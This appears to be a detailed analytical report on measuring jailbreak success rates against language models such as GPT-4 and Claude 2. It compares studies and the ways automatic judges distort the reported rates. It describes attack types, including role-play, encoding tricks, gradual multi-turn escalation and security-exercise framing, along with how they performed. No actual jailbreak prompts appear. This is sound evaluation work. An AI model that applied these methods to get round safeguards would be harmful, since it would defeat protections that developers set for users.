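Partial answers are harder to judge because people can reasonably disagree about them. The judge instructions in *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) do not count vague or very short answers as successes, nor replies that discuss the request without carrying it out. They do count an answer with warnings if it still satisfies the request. Another tester could draw the line elsewhere and get a different rate from the same replies. Judge models also vary in how well they match human labels. Davis and colleagues tested judge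 models on 34 incomplete answers that people had labelled as fulfilling a harmful request. One model recognised 7, a second about 11 and a third 25.

The success rate of a multi-turn attack also depends on how much of the conversation the judge reads. A judge that reads only the last reply will record a failed attack if the model refuses the final request, even if the model gave useful material earlier. If the attacker has split a task into parts, no single reply contains the whole answer. A judge that reads the whole conversation can put the parts together, but it may also attribute the attacker's text to the model. One harmful reply at any turn is enough for success under the definition in the survey by Li and colleagues, so a tester who scores only the last reply is measuring something narrower.

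### The same judge on different models

A judge that made the same mistakes on every model would distort all the rates in a similar way, and a ranking might survive. Song and colleagues found that the mistakes differ a great deal. MultiBreak is a set of 10,389 scripted multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 harmful goals. People checked a sample of verdicts from two automatic judges, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard and a small GPT model. (The paper calls the second judge GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another.)

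In the next table, agreement is the share of the judge's verdicts that matched the human verdicts. Cohen's kappa corrects this for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that the judge labeled harmful.

| Target | Llama Guard: agreement | Kappa | False positives | GPT judge: agreement | Kappa | False positives |
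|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 77% | 0.15 | 60% | 13% | 0.01 | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 0.12 | 56% | 14% | 0.00 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78% | 0.53 | 18% | 89% | 0.74 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79% | 0.34 | 0% | 91% | 0.54 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 0.83 | 2% | 46% | 0.15 | 2% |

The GPT judge had no false positives on the DeepSeek model, but only because it labeled nearly every reply harmless, including almost all of those that people considered harmful. The choice of judge therefore changes which model a buyer would consider safer. In the full benchmark, with one attempt per attack, the success rates were 83% for the DeepSeek model and 75% for GPT-4.1-mini when Llama Guard was the judge, but 27% and 80% with the GPT judge.

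The false-positive rates are based on few replies. Song and colleagues don't report the sample size, but their percentages suggest 149 replies per target, of which people judged only 15 harmless for the DeepSeek model and 11 for GPT-4.1-mini. If so, Llama Guard's 60% rate for the DeepSeek model is 9 out of 15, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 80%, and its 0% rate for GPT-4.1-mini is 0 out of 11. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

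The benchmark also has a selection effect. Song and colleagues built it from attacks that Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini had scored as successful on a group of open-weight models, so some attacks may be included only because the judges made mistakes. Two newer judges gave attack success rates of 74% and 44% for the DeepSeek model.

Chouldechova and colleagues report that the ranking of two commercial models in an attack study by Andriushchenko and colleagues reversed depending on the judge. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noted that both kinds of judge often mistook a particular type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models.

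### Changing only the judge's model

Davis and colleagues kept the judge's instructions fixed and changed the language model that applied them. For one attack on a small Qwen model, the reported success rate was 6% with one judge model, 10% with another and 88% with a third. This range overstates the scoring error, because the judge model also guided the attack while it ran. Each rate comes from a separate run, and some runs may really have produced more harmful replies than others.

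Their test on replies that people had already labelled compares the judges more cleanly, because every judge scored the same text. People had marked 21% of 1,361 replies from the public StrongREJECT dataset as successful jailbreaks. The three judge models would have reported 1%, 2% and 20%, and the refusal-phrase judge 73%. The third model, Gemma 4 12B, got close to the right rate partly by luck, because its roughly 105 false positives nearly cancelled out its 128 missed jailbreaks. If fewer of the attacks had succeeded, it would have missed fewer jailbreaks and wrongly flagged more harmless replies, so its rate would have been too high.

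Davis and colleagues propose a different kind of judge, in which a language model is given only the reply and reconstructs the request that the reply would answer. The method then checks whether this reconstruction matches the original request better than it matches several similar decoys. For the attack whose rate had ranged from 6% to 88%, the range narrowed to between 36% and 48%. The method accepts missed jailbreaks to avoid false positives, which Davis and colleagues blame for inflated success rates. That fits the refusal-phrase judge, but two of the three plain language-model judges erred heavily toward missing jailbreaks. The experiments used small judge models and single-turn replies, so they don't show how a frontier model would judge a long conversation.

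### What a 10% false-positive rate does to a low rate

The effect of judge errors is simple to calculate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ its false-positive rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the tester will report on average as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Take a judge that recognises 90% of real successes and has a false-positive rate of 10%, which is about what Gemma had on the StrongREJECT replies. In 1,000 hypothetical conversations it would produce these results:

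| True rate | Real successes recognised | False positives | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 10.8% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 11.6% |
| 4% | 36 | 96 | 13.2% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50.0% |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 74.0% |

When the true rate is 2%, the reported rate is almost six times too high, and 98 of the 116 reported successes are false. The error also makes differences between models look smaller. A model with a true rate of 4% is jailbroken four times as often as one with a true rate of 1%, but their reported rates are 13.2% and 10.8%. At a true rate of 50%, the same judge's reported rate is correct on average. Judge errors therefore matter most for the models that resist best, which are the ones a careful buyer is likely to be choosing between.

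A tester who knows $t$ and $f$ can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}.$$

For a reported rate of 11.6%, this gives 2%. But if the false-positive rate were 8%, the answer would be 4.4%, and if it were 11%, the answer would be 0.8%. When success rates are low, it is usually better to have people read every conversation the judge flagged. There are only 116 in this example, and reading them removes the false positives, though it doesn't find the two successes the judge missed.

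If the judge in a multi-turn test scores every reply and one harmful verdict counts as a jailbreak, each reply is another chance to misjudge a harmless conversation. With ten replies and an independent 10% chance of a false positive on each, 65% of harmless conversations would count as jailbreaks. Even a 1% chance per reply gives almost 10%. Errors probably cluster within conversations, which lowers these figures, but a false-positive rate measured on single replies still does not apply to whole conversations.

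Equal judge accuracy on two models doesn't make their attack success rates comparable either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge labels 80% of the replies from each correctly, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%. This happens, for instance, if the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first model, but 76% and 16% on the second.

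### What a published rate must include

Some red-teaming doesn't need any of this. One documented jailbreak proves that a model can fail in that way, and its developer can work on it without knowing a rate. A buyer who wants to compare models needs more. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they are measuring, to compare only matching quantities, to check that the goals are really harmful, and to report the judge's performance separately for each target and attack. Zhang and colleagues add the attack budget. Together with the statistical points about counting and sample size, this gives a list of what a buyer should look for:

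- The exact model version, the test date, the settings and system prompt, and which safeguards were active.
- The source and number of the goals, with enough examples to check that answering them would break a rule, and whether the tester developed the attack on the same goals.
- Whether the rate counts conversations or goals, how many attempts each goal received, and how the tester combined them.
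- The full attack budget, including retries and restarts.
- The judge's model and instructions, the score that counted as success, whether it read one reply or the whole conversation, and whether it also guided the attack.
- The judge's false positives and missed successes on each target, checked against human labels, with the number of labels.
- A confidence interval that treats repeated attempts on one goal as related.

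If both models come from the same study, the goals, budget and judge are usually the same, and the judge's error on each model is the item most likely to be missing. If the rates come from different studies, a difference in any of these items could explain the gap. The buyer can then ask both testers for the full conversations and have one judge, checked by people, rescore them all. That fixes a difference in judging, but a difference in budget or goals usually requires a new test.

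## What success rates were reported for GPT-4 and Claude 2?

*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, 2025), a preprint by one independent researcher, reports that jailbreaks succeeded 87.2% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 82.5% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Two open-weight models had lower rates, 71.3% for Mistral 7B and 69.4% for Vicuna-13B.

None of these is a multi-turn rate. Each one pools four types of attack, for which Pathade also gives separate rates:

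- Role-play: 89.6%
- Logic traps, which use conditions or moral dilemmas: 81.4%
- Encoding tricks, which disguise the text of a request: 76.2%
- Multi-turn dialogues: 68.7%

Multi-turn attacks had the lowest success rate of the four attack types. The rates by type seem to combine all four models, since they average 79% and the rates by model average 78%. The text gives no separate multi-turn rate for GPT-4 or Claude 2, so their overall rates of 87.2% and 82.5% can't be quoted as multi-turn success rates.

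### What Pathade tested

Pathade collected more than 1,400 prompts from public jailbreak repositories, Reddit and Discord forums, and earlier academic datasets, then checked each one by hand and assigned it to a type. A script sent the prompts to the models and scored the replies using three signals: trigger words, a GPT model's assessment of harm, and how far the reply's meaning was from a standard refusal. Pathade doesn't explain how the signals were combined into a verdict.

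People tend to post jailbreaks that have already worked for them, so a high success rate on a collection of such prompts is evidence that known jailbreaks kept working. It doesn't mean that a typical attempt would succeed 87% of the time.

The success rate also varied by subject, with 85.5% for political content, 79.4% for legal content, 76.1% for explicit content and 58.3% for malicious code. Pathade says the political prompts involved campaign advice or fake lobbying, and a model can often give campaign advice without breaking any rule. If many of the prompts were this mild, the overall rate would be high even for a model that reliably refused dangerous requests.

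It is also unclear how many attempts each prompt got. Pathade reports that a successful jailbreak took just under 17 minutes on average for GPT-4 and about 21.7 minutes for Mistral. One exchange takes seconds, so the tests may have included rewording and retries, in which case the rates aren't for single attempts.

### Checking the paper

The biggest gap for this report is that Pathade doesn't give the number of multi-turn prompts, the number of turns, or whether the later messages responded to the model's replies or followed a fixed script. If the four types were equally common, there would be about 350 multi-turn prompts, and the 68.7% success rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 50 prompts, the margin would be about 13 points, and multi-turn attacks might not be the least successful type.

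Pathade doesn't report how often the automatic verdicts matched human ones. He mentions five dominant failure patterns but lists only four, which add up to 89%. One of the four is a complete refusal, which is what a safe model should produce, and another covers incorrect or evasive answers. Readers can't tell whether an evasive answer counted as a successful attack.

Pathade's success and transfer rates are inconsistent if every prompt ran on every model. Out of 100 prompts, about 87 worked on GPT-4 and about 17 failed on Claude 2. Even if all 17 had worked on GPT-4, the other 70 of the 87 would have worked on both models, a transfer rate of at least 80%. Pathade reports 64.1%. The same calculation for transfer from GPT-4 to Vicuna gives at least 65%, but Pathade reports 59.7%. Either the prompts didn't all run on every model, Pathade measured transfer differently, or at least one of the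 rates is wrong.

The version of GPT-4 is also uncertain. Pathade calls it the "March 2024 snapshot". A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that customers can request by name. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 2026 shutdown dates for several GPT-4 snapshots, but none is from March 2024; the nearest are from January and April. The label might refer to gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI's 2023 notice *Function calling and other API updates* identifies as the original version announced that March. Or Pathade may have run the tests in March 2024 and used whichever snapshot the name "gpt-4" then pointed to, probably gpt-4-0613.

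Finally, the paper names two academic datasets, JailbreakBench and PromptBench, as sources of prompts, but its references for them lead to other papers. These errors are small, but together with the missing details they make it hard to reconstruct what Pathade did.

### Is Claude 2 safer than GPT-4 on these figures?

The difference between 87.2% and 82.5% is 4.7 points. With 1,400 independent prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 7 points. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

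The prompts probably aren't independent, though. Pathade compares jailbreaks, which spread and change on forums, to strains of malware, so the collection may contain many variations on the same few ideas. If so, the real margin of error is wider.

Errors by the judge could also account for the whole difference. Suppose the true rate is 80% for both models and the judge recognises every real success. If it also wrongly counts 36% of the failed attacks on GPT-4 and 12.5% of those on Claude 2 as successes, the reported rates will be 87.2% and 82.5%. False-positive rates that far apart are realistic, given how much one judge's rate varied between models in the study by Song and colleagues. Pathade's figures therefore don't show which model was harder to jailbreak.

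### Other published rates

Three other studies help put these rates in context. *HarmBench* included two versions each of GPT-4 and Claude 2 in its first comparison. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known gradual-escalation attack, and tested it on GPT-4. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) tailored single-turn attacks to each target, including Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

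| Study | Attack and budget | Judge | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathade | Four types pooled, number of attempts unclear | Three automatic signals | 87.2% (snapshot unclear) | 82.5% (July 2023 version) |
| *HarmBench* | Fixed set of public jailbreak templates | Trained classifier | 11.3% (0613), 2.6% (Turbo 1106) | 0.3% (2.0), 0.3% (2.1) |
| *HarmBench* | Single message that a program revises after each reply | Trained classifier | 39.3% (0613), 33.0% (Turbo 1106) | 4.8% (2.0), 2.8% (2.1) |
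| *HarmBench* | Messages developed against GPT-4, then reused | Trained classifier | 54.8% (0613), 58.5% (Turbo 1106) | 0.8% (2.0), 0.8% (2.1) |
| *Great, Now Write an Article About That* | Gradual escalation, up to ten rounds, average of ten runs | GPT-4 | 56.2% | Not tested |
| *Great, Now Write an Article About That* | The same, at least one success in ten runs | GPT-4 | 98.0% | Not tested |
| *Great, Now Write an Article About That* | Gradual escalation by hand, ten tasks | Manual | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
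| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Single-turn attack tailored to the model | GPT-4, highest score only | – | 100% (2.0), 100% (2.1) |

Reported success rates range from 2.6% to 98% for GPT-4 and from 0.3% to 100% for Claude 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues also quote earlier published rates of 61% for Claude 2.0 and 68% for Claude 2.1, from studies that used different requests and, in some cases, a different judge. Their own 100% rate for Claude 2.1 is doubtful because the judge gave false positives on that model.

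### The same kind of prompt, 82.5% and 0.3%

The public templates in *HarmBench* are the closest match to Pathade's prompts. Like Pathade's, they come from a collection of jailbreaks shared online, and both studies tested Claude 2 through Anthropic's API. Yet Pathade reports a success rate of 82.5% against Claude 2, while *HarmBench* reports 0.3%.

The order of the models also differs. With its templates, *HarmBench* found rates of 58.0% for Mistral 7B, 40.0% for Vicuna-13B, 11.3% for GPT-4 and 0.3% for Claude 2, whereas Pathade found the two open-weight models harder to jailbreak than the other two. The *HarmBench* order is the expected one, because Mistral 7B had no specific safety training, while OpenAI and Anthropic had put a lot of work into theirs. Pathade suggests that GPT-4's rate was high because it follows instructions so well. That could be right if Pathade's judge counted only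 competent answers, since a weak model may try to comply and do it badly. The *HarmBench* judge counts a clear attempt even if, for example, the code contains errors.

Three other differences could have contributed to the gap:

- The requests. *HarmBench* combined its templates with requests that its developers had selected for being clearly harmful, and removed those that most people would make for innocent reasons. Pathade's collection included subjects such as campaign advice.
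- The selection of prompts. *HarmBench* tried a fixed set of templates on every request, whether or not they suited it. Pathade's prompts may each have arrived with a request for which someone already knew they worked.
- The judge. In a check against human labels, the *HarmBench* classifier agreed with people 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for a method that mainly looks for refusals. Pathade's judge partly relied on comparing replies with refusals.

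The judge could have greatly affected the reported rate. Davis and colleagues found that a judge that looks only for refusal phrases can report several times the true rate. Pathade's judge also used a GPT model, so it may have been much more accurate, but there is no measurement to confirm this. The *HarmBench* rate can at least be checked indirectly. If the classifier had mistaken even 5% of Claude 2's harmless replies for harmful ones, the reported rate could not have been as low as 0.3%.

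It is hard to say how much each of these differences contributed. The 0.3% figure is better documented, but it measures only Claude 2's response to one set of old templates, and other attacks succeeded more often.

### Why one study can give GPT-4 several rates

Even within *HarmBench*, the rate for GPT-4 varies widely with the type of request. Without any attack, GPT-4 0613 complied with 10% of the standard harmful requests and 52% of the harmful requests that came with a realistic context. A tester who used only the contextual requests would conclude that a jailbreak was often unnecessary.

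The public templates lowered the success rate against GPT-4 0613 on the standard requests from 10.0% to 3.9%. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise well-known jailbreaks, so it refused more often when a request was wrapped in one. If so, a low rate for public templates may show only that the developer already knew about them.

Success rates also depend on the model snapshot, but a newer snapshot does not always lower them. From GPT-4 0613 to GPT-4 Turbo 1106, the success rate of the public templates fell from 11.3% to 2.6%, while the rate for messages that a program had developed against GPT-4 rose from 54.8% to 58.5%. The uncertainty about Pathade's snapshot could therefore hide a real difference between models.

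Those developed messages are also a poor way to compare GPT-4 with Claude 2. The program searched for messages that worked on GPT-4, and *HarmBench* then sent the same messages to the other models. Claude 2's rate of 0.8% shows that these attacks rarely carried over. An attacker targeting Claude 2 would develop the attack on that model, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did when they reported a 100% success rate.

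Another reason the two companies' rates aren't directly comparable is that Anthropic's API applied filters that the *HarmBench* testers couldn't remove, while OpenAI's API had none as far as they knew. The low rates for Claude 2 therefore describe the model and its filters together. That combined measurement was relevant to a company that used Claude 2 through that API, but not to a researcher studying refusal training.

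### Multi-turn attacks on GPT-4

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* reports the clearest multi-turn results for GPT-4. It used 50 tasks from AdvBench, an older public list of harmful requests. An attack program running on GPT-4 held ten separate conversations for each task. Each conversation lasted up to ten rounds, and the program could withdraw and reword up to ten messages that GPT-4 had refused. GPT-4 also judged the results, and a second GPT-4 judge checked the first one's reasoning for mistakes.

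The paper doesn't list a snapshot in its description of the targets, but it lists GPT-4's limit as 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, which fits the original GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 Turbo.

The same test included four other attacks:

| Attack on GPT-4 | Average success rate | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation (multi-turn) | 56.2% | 98.0% |
| Message revised after each reply (single-turn) | 40.0% | 76.0% |
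| Many examples in one long message (single-turn) | 37.0% | 86.0% |
| Preliminary questions before the request (multi-turn) | 35.6% | 82.0% |
| Chain of Attack (multi-turn) | 22.0% | 22.0% |

The first column is close to ASR@1, and the second is ASR@10 for every attack except Chain of Attack. The testers didn't repeat that attack ten times because it normally runs several conversations in parallel. Its 22% in the second column therefore isn't comparable to the 98% above it.

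PAIR, the attack that revises a single message, also appears in *HarmBench*, where it succeeded against GPT-4 0613 39.3% of the time. That is almost the same as the 40.0% average here, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the requests, the judge and the attacker's model were all different. With ten runs, PAIR's rate here was 76.0%. This doesn't contradict the *HarmBench* result, because most of the difference comes from the number of runs.

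PAIR also shows that difficulty varied widely between tasks. Nearly a quarter of them failed in all ten runs, whereas fewer than 1% would be expected to if every task had a 40% chance of success in each run.

Gradual escalation succeeded on 49 of the 50 tasks, which gives a 95% interval from about 90% to almost 100%. On another 100 tasks, chosen at random from HarmBench, its success rate against GPT-4 averaged 63.2%, and it succeeded at least once on 91 of them. The testers then completed the other nine by hand, so a patient person could exceed the 91% limit of this program with this budget.

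One reason for caution about these rates is that the judges also guided the attack. After each reply, the program received a verdict and a score and used them to write the next message, so it could learn to satisfy the judge without getting a truly harmful answer. *HarmBench* doesn't allow attacks to use its final judge this way, because an attack can become tuned to the judge's mistakes. The testers did read the best results to remove false positives, which helps.

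Second, GPT-4 served as attacker, target and judge in the test. The paper acknowledges that the judge sometimes labelled a reply a failure because its content was harmful, even though the reply completed the task. The second judge corrected some of these errors but introduced a few new ones. The rates could therefore be slightly too low or too high.

Success also depended on how many refused messages the program could withdraw, which the testers varied on a separate set of 15 tasks. Without withdrawals, one election-misinformation task still succeeded in every run, but a task to write an extremist manifesto became much harder. Allowing twice as many rounds made up for part of the loss. The fastest successes on these 15 tasks took 2.8 turns on average. Two tasks succeeded at the first message, so a "multi-turn" success rate can include jailbreaks that needed only one turn.

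### Why multi-turn came last in Pathade's study

Pathade found multi-turn attacks to be the least successful type, while gradual escalation was the most successful attack in the test on GPT-4. This could be because Pathade collected the prompts from public sources. A conversation copied from a forum has fixed messages written in response to another model's replies, so if the new target answers differently, the next message may not make sense.

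*Great, Now Write an Article About That* reports an experiment in which testers sent GPT-4 the unchanged messages from successful conversations with other models. The messages still worked for many tasks, including the election task, where they succeeded at least 90% of the time. But success rates fell to nearly 0% on some of the harder tasks, and conversations that adapted to GPT-4 did better overall.

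If Pathade replayed fixed conversations, 68.7% is the success rate for fixed scripts, and an adaptive attack would probably have had a higher rate. The paper doesn't contain enough detail to confirm this. Another possibility is that Pathade's role-play prompts contained easier requests.

### Multi-turn attacks on Claude 2

There is much less evidence for Claude 2. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* tested it only by hand, through Anthropic's chat service, and succeeded on all ten tasks. The researchers couldn't run their attack program on the model because they hadn't yet received the API access they had applied for.

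Gradual escalation broke Claude 2 on all ten tasks, which proves it could work on a range of subjects. That result isn't comparable to the 56.2% success rate, because a person could keep trying until something worked, and the paper presents these tests as illustrations. Even if the ten tasks had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would extend down to 72%.

The *HarmBench* attacks on Claude 2 in the rows above were all single-turn, and none succeeded more than 4.8% of the time. A buyer in early 2024 could reasonably have taken this as a sign of strong resistance, but within months testers using only a chat window had got the same model to complete every task they tried.

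### When the models went out of service

Anthropic retired Claude 2.0 and 2.1 on July 21, 2025, six months after announcing the retirement, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to either model now fail on the platforms that Anthropic runs. Partners such as Amazon Bedrock set their own retirement dates.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in stages. It shut down the original snapshot, gpt-4-0314, and the January 2024 preview on March 26, 2026. It scheduled gpt-4-0613, the snapshot customers got when they requested "gpt-4", and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026. The schedule lists the GPT-4 Turbo 1106 preview under both dates. OpenAI's later list of upcoming shutdowns includes none of these snapshots. The schedule does not cover ChatGPT, and OpenAI notes that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

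Few people outside the two companies can therefore repeat these tests. Anthropic lists the loss of access for comparative studies as one of the downsides of retiring a model, and it has committed to preserving the models' trained parameters. If Pathade kept the replies, someone could still rescore them with a better judge, which would settle several of the questions above. Nobody can measure Claude 2's missing multi-turn rate unless Anthropic or one of its partners provides access.

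### What the figures can still be used for

The *HarmBench* rates are the most useful as a baseline because the requests and classifier are public. The classifier is based on an open-weight model so that it would not change or disappear, as a closed model might. A tester can run the same attacks on a current model and compare the results with those for GPT-4 in early 2024. But model developers have had the same requests and templates since then and may have trained their models on them, so a low rate on a new model could partly reflect that training.

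The rates for gradual escalation are harder to extend to new models. The attack program is open source and works with other models, but the published rates came from tests that used GPT-4 as both attacker and judge. Replacing GPT-4 in those roles would not give a rate comparable with the old 56.2%. To measure change over time, a company should store the replies from the models it tests and use an open-weight judge that it can keep using.

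Pathade's rates can't serve as a baseline for multi-turn attacks. The study's four attack types are still a reasonable starting point for a test plan, and it provides some evidence that publicly shared jailbreaks could work on commercial models. An organisation that needs a multi-turn rate for GPT-4 can use 56% per conversation and 98% in ten conversations, as long as it also states that the figures come from a test with 50 tasks, ten rounds and a GPT-4 judge. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about the models that have replaced it.

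## Does the conversation add anything beyond more attempts?

Multi-turn attacks often have higher success rates than single-turn ones, which could be due to the context or to the extra attempts. A harmless framing or a run of cooperative replies may lead the model to answer a request it would have refused at the start. But an attacker who sends ten messages also has ten chances to find a wording that works, and might have done equally well with ten separate conversations.

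Extra attempts alone can produce a large gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates. Suppose a model complies with 5% of hostile messages, regardless of what came before them. Its single-turn success rate is 5%, but its rate over ten messages is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. So a gap like the ones Cisco reports isn't by itself evidence that conversations weaken refusals.

The timing of the successes gives a hint. Let $h_t$ be the chance that message $t$ succeeds if every earlier message in the conversation failed. The chance of at least one success within $T$ messages is then

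$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t).$$

If a conversation only provides more attempts, $h_t$ should stay level or fall, since the attacker can achieve the easy goals early and leave the hard ones. If context weakens refusals, $h_t$ should rise. But it could also rise because the attacker learns from the replies, so the timing of successes can't settle whether context weakens refusals.

### The test that separates them

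A proper test keeps the goals, the judge, the attack program and the number of messages the same, and changes only whether the messages share a history. With ten messages per goal, a tester could run these versions:

| Version | Does the target receive the earlier messages? | Does the attacker read the earlier replies? |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh starts with feedback | No | Yes |
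| Fresh starts without feedback | No | No |

If an attacker achieves more goals in one conversation than in ten fresh starts with feedback, the context helps the attacker. If the attacker does equally well both ways, the conversation only provided more attempts. The difference between fresh starts with and without feedback measures how much the attacker gains by reading the replies, a gain that is easy to mistake for an effect of context.

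For the test to be fair, messages that the attacker withdraws and rewords have to count towards the ten. The judge should score one reply at a time in every version, because a judge that reads a whole conversation has more text in which to find harm. Each message also has to make sense by itself, since a request to expand the previous answer means nothing in a fresh conversation. This requirement excludes attacks that split a task into parts, so the test may understate how much context can help an attacker.

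*Great, Now Write an Article About That* came fairly close to testing whether the conversation adds anything beyond more attempts, by comparing gradual escalation with the single-turn attack PAIR. But the two attack programs write different messages, so context may not be why gradual escalation did better. Each of the studies below also leaves out part of the test.

### Expert testers and automated attacks

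Some of the largest gaps come from tests with human attackers. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences over several turns. The study came from Scale AI, which does commercial red-teaming. The abstract reports success rates above 70% against defences that had single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks.

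All four defences were modified versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. CYGNET is a closed product from Gray Swan AI, and the other three are public. None was a commercial chat model like GPT-4 or Claude. The attacks tried to elicit 240 HarmBench behaviours.

| Defence | Human testers, multi-turn | Best single automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
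| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' tests) | 0% (its developers' tests) |

On these figures, only LAT and CYGNET fit both halves of the claim. The testers' success rate was well below 70% on RR, and the automated attacks' success rate was well above single digits on DERTA.

The gaps are still large, but the human and automated attacks differed in more than format. The human attackers were experts, most of whom had tested at least three frontier models before release. Each had 30 minutes per goal and could send any number of messages, and up to three people could try the same goal from scratch. The automated attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings. The judging also differed slightly, but this probably lowered the human success rates, because both human reviewers and a GPT-4o judge had to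 accept each success. Li and colleagues at Scale AI warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison.

The study reports that 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn. This doesn't prove that the earlier turns were necessary. If a tester got a refusal, reworded the request and succeeded, the second message might have worked just as well in a new conversation. The study suggests limiting human testers to a single turn as future work, which would provide much of the missing comparison between single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

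The testers' comments on the four defences are more informative about context. One wrote that a single nonsense reply from RR, which is how that defence responds when it detects harm, spoiled the rest of the conversation and forced a restart. Another found that once LAT had refused, it was very hard to get it to engage again. A tester of CYGNET, by contrast, thought it was more willing to discuss harmful material after it had already done so on its own terms. These are only impressions, but they suggest that once a model has cooperated or refused, it can become more likely to do the same again.

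That could also be why withdrawing refused messages helped the attack program in the GPT-4 tests. But withdrawing a message removes the refusal from the history and also gives the attacker another attempt, so even this result fits both explanations.

### Success rates by number of turns

Song and colleagues took the goals behind the two- to six-message scripts in MultiBreak, the attack set described earlier, and had another program write a single-turn attack for each goal. With one attempt per attack, the scripts succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of messages increased. In the five categories of harm where single-turn attacks did worst, six-message scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8% (apparently percentage points).

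Since the scripts are fixed, the attacker can't have benefited from reading the replies. Context is one possible reason for the wider gap, but there are others. Different programs wrote the two kinds of attack. The benchmark's developers had also selected the scripts for success, and the paper describes no such selection for the single messages. Choosing the five categories with the lowest single-turn rates also exaggerates the improvement, because some of those rates were probably low by chance.

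In the same study, Song and colleagues ran the same scripts up to ten times each, which shows how much repetition alone adds. On Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama Guard as the judge, MultiBreak's success rate rose from 68% in one run to 94% in ten. For RedQueen, an older set of template-based conversations, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 38% to 89% with the GPT judge. This 51-point gain is larger than any reported gain from adding turns. It came from random variation in the replies, although the judge's false positives also accumulate over ten runs.

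### The same words in one message or several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) come closest to the proper test in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution code and sent each one both as a single message and as a multi-turn conversation that split the same text across several messages. Only the last message in the conversation contained a request, so the multi-turn format gave the attacker no extra attempts. People labelled the results for both formats.

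Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the multi-turn format succeeded 24.1% of the time and the single-turn format 21.0%. With 382 labelled cases, the 3.1-point difference could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval is about −3 to 9 points, assuming the two rates are independent.

The differences are larger on individual models than in the averages. Of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only in the multi-turn format and 8.3% only in the single-turn format. A tester who used only single messages would have missed the 41.7%. On GPT-3.5, by contrast, every attack that worked in the multi-turn format also worked in the single-turn format, and a third of the successful attacks worked only in the single-turn format.

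Gibbs and colleagues think comprehension explains part of this. GPT-3.5 understood only 25% of the coded requests sent in one message and 17% of those sent over several, and a model can't comply with a request it can't decode. Among the requests it understood, the jailbreak success rate was 36.1% over several messages and 28.7% in one. This supports the context explanation, though the two rates cover different sets of requests.

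The result for Claude 3 Opus is weaker than it looks. The percentages are consistent with 12 successes, of which five occurred only in the multi-turn format, one only in the single-turn format, and six in both. If those were the counts, chance alone would split the six that occurred in only one format at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time.

Each attack also ran only once per format, although replies vary from run to run. If an attack has the same 50% chance of success in both formats, running it once in each will produce at least one success 75% of the time and exactly one success 50% of the time. Two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded at least once would then seem to depend on the format. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that random variation could affect the size of their result but doubt that it explains all of it.

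The context in this experiment was also limited. The early messages contained pieces of a code, and the model's replies were often questions about what was missing. Gradual escalation is supposed to work by building up a cooperative history or a plausible reason for the request, and nothing in this conversation did either.

### When the successes came in ADVERSA

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used an attack program to hold 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five goals and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attack succeeded in four conversations, three of them in the first round, before there was any history to exploit. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied in the second round after the attacker presented the request as part of a security exercise.

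The success rate $h_t$ was 3 in 15 in the first round and 1 in 12 in the second. The other 11 conversations ran for a combined 88 more rounds without a success. The attack program refused to write a message three times in the whole study, so the target faced slightly fewer than 88 attacks in those rounds. The judges' scores in these conversations fell towards clear refusal.

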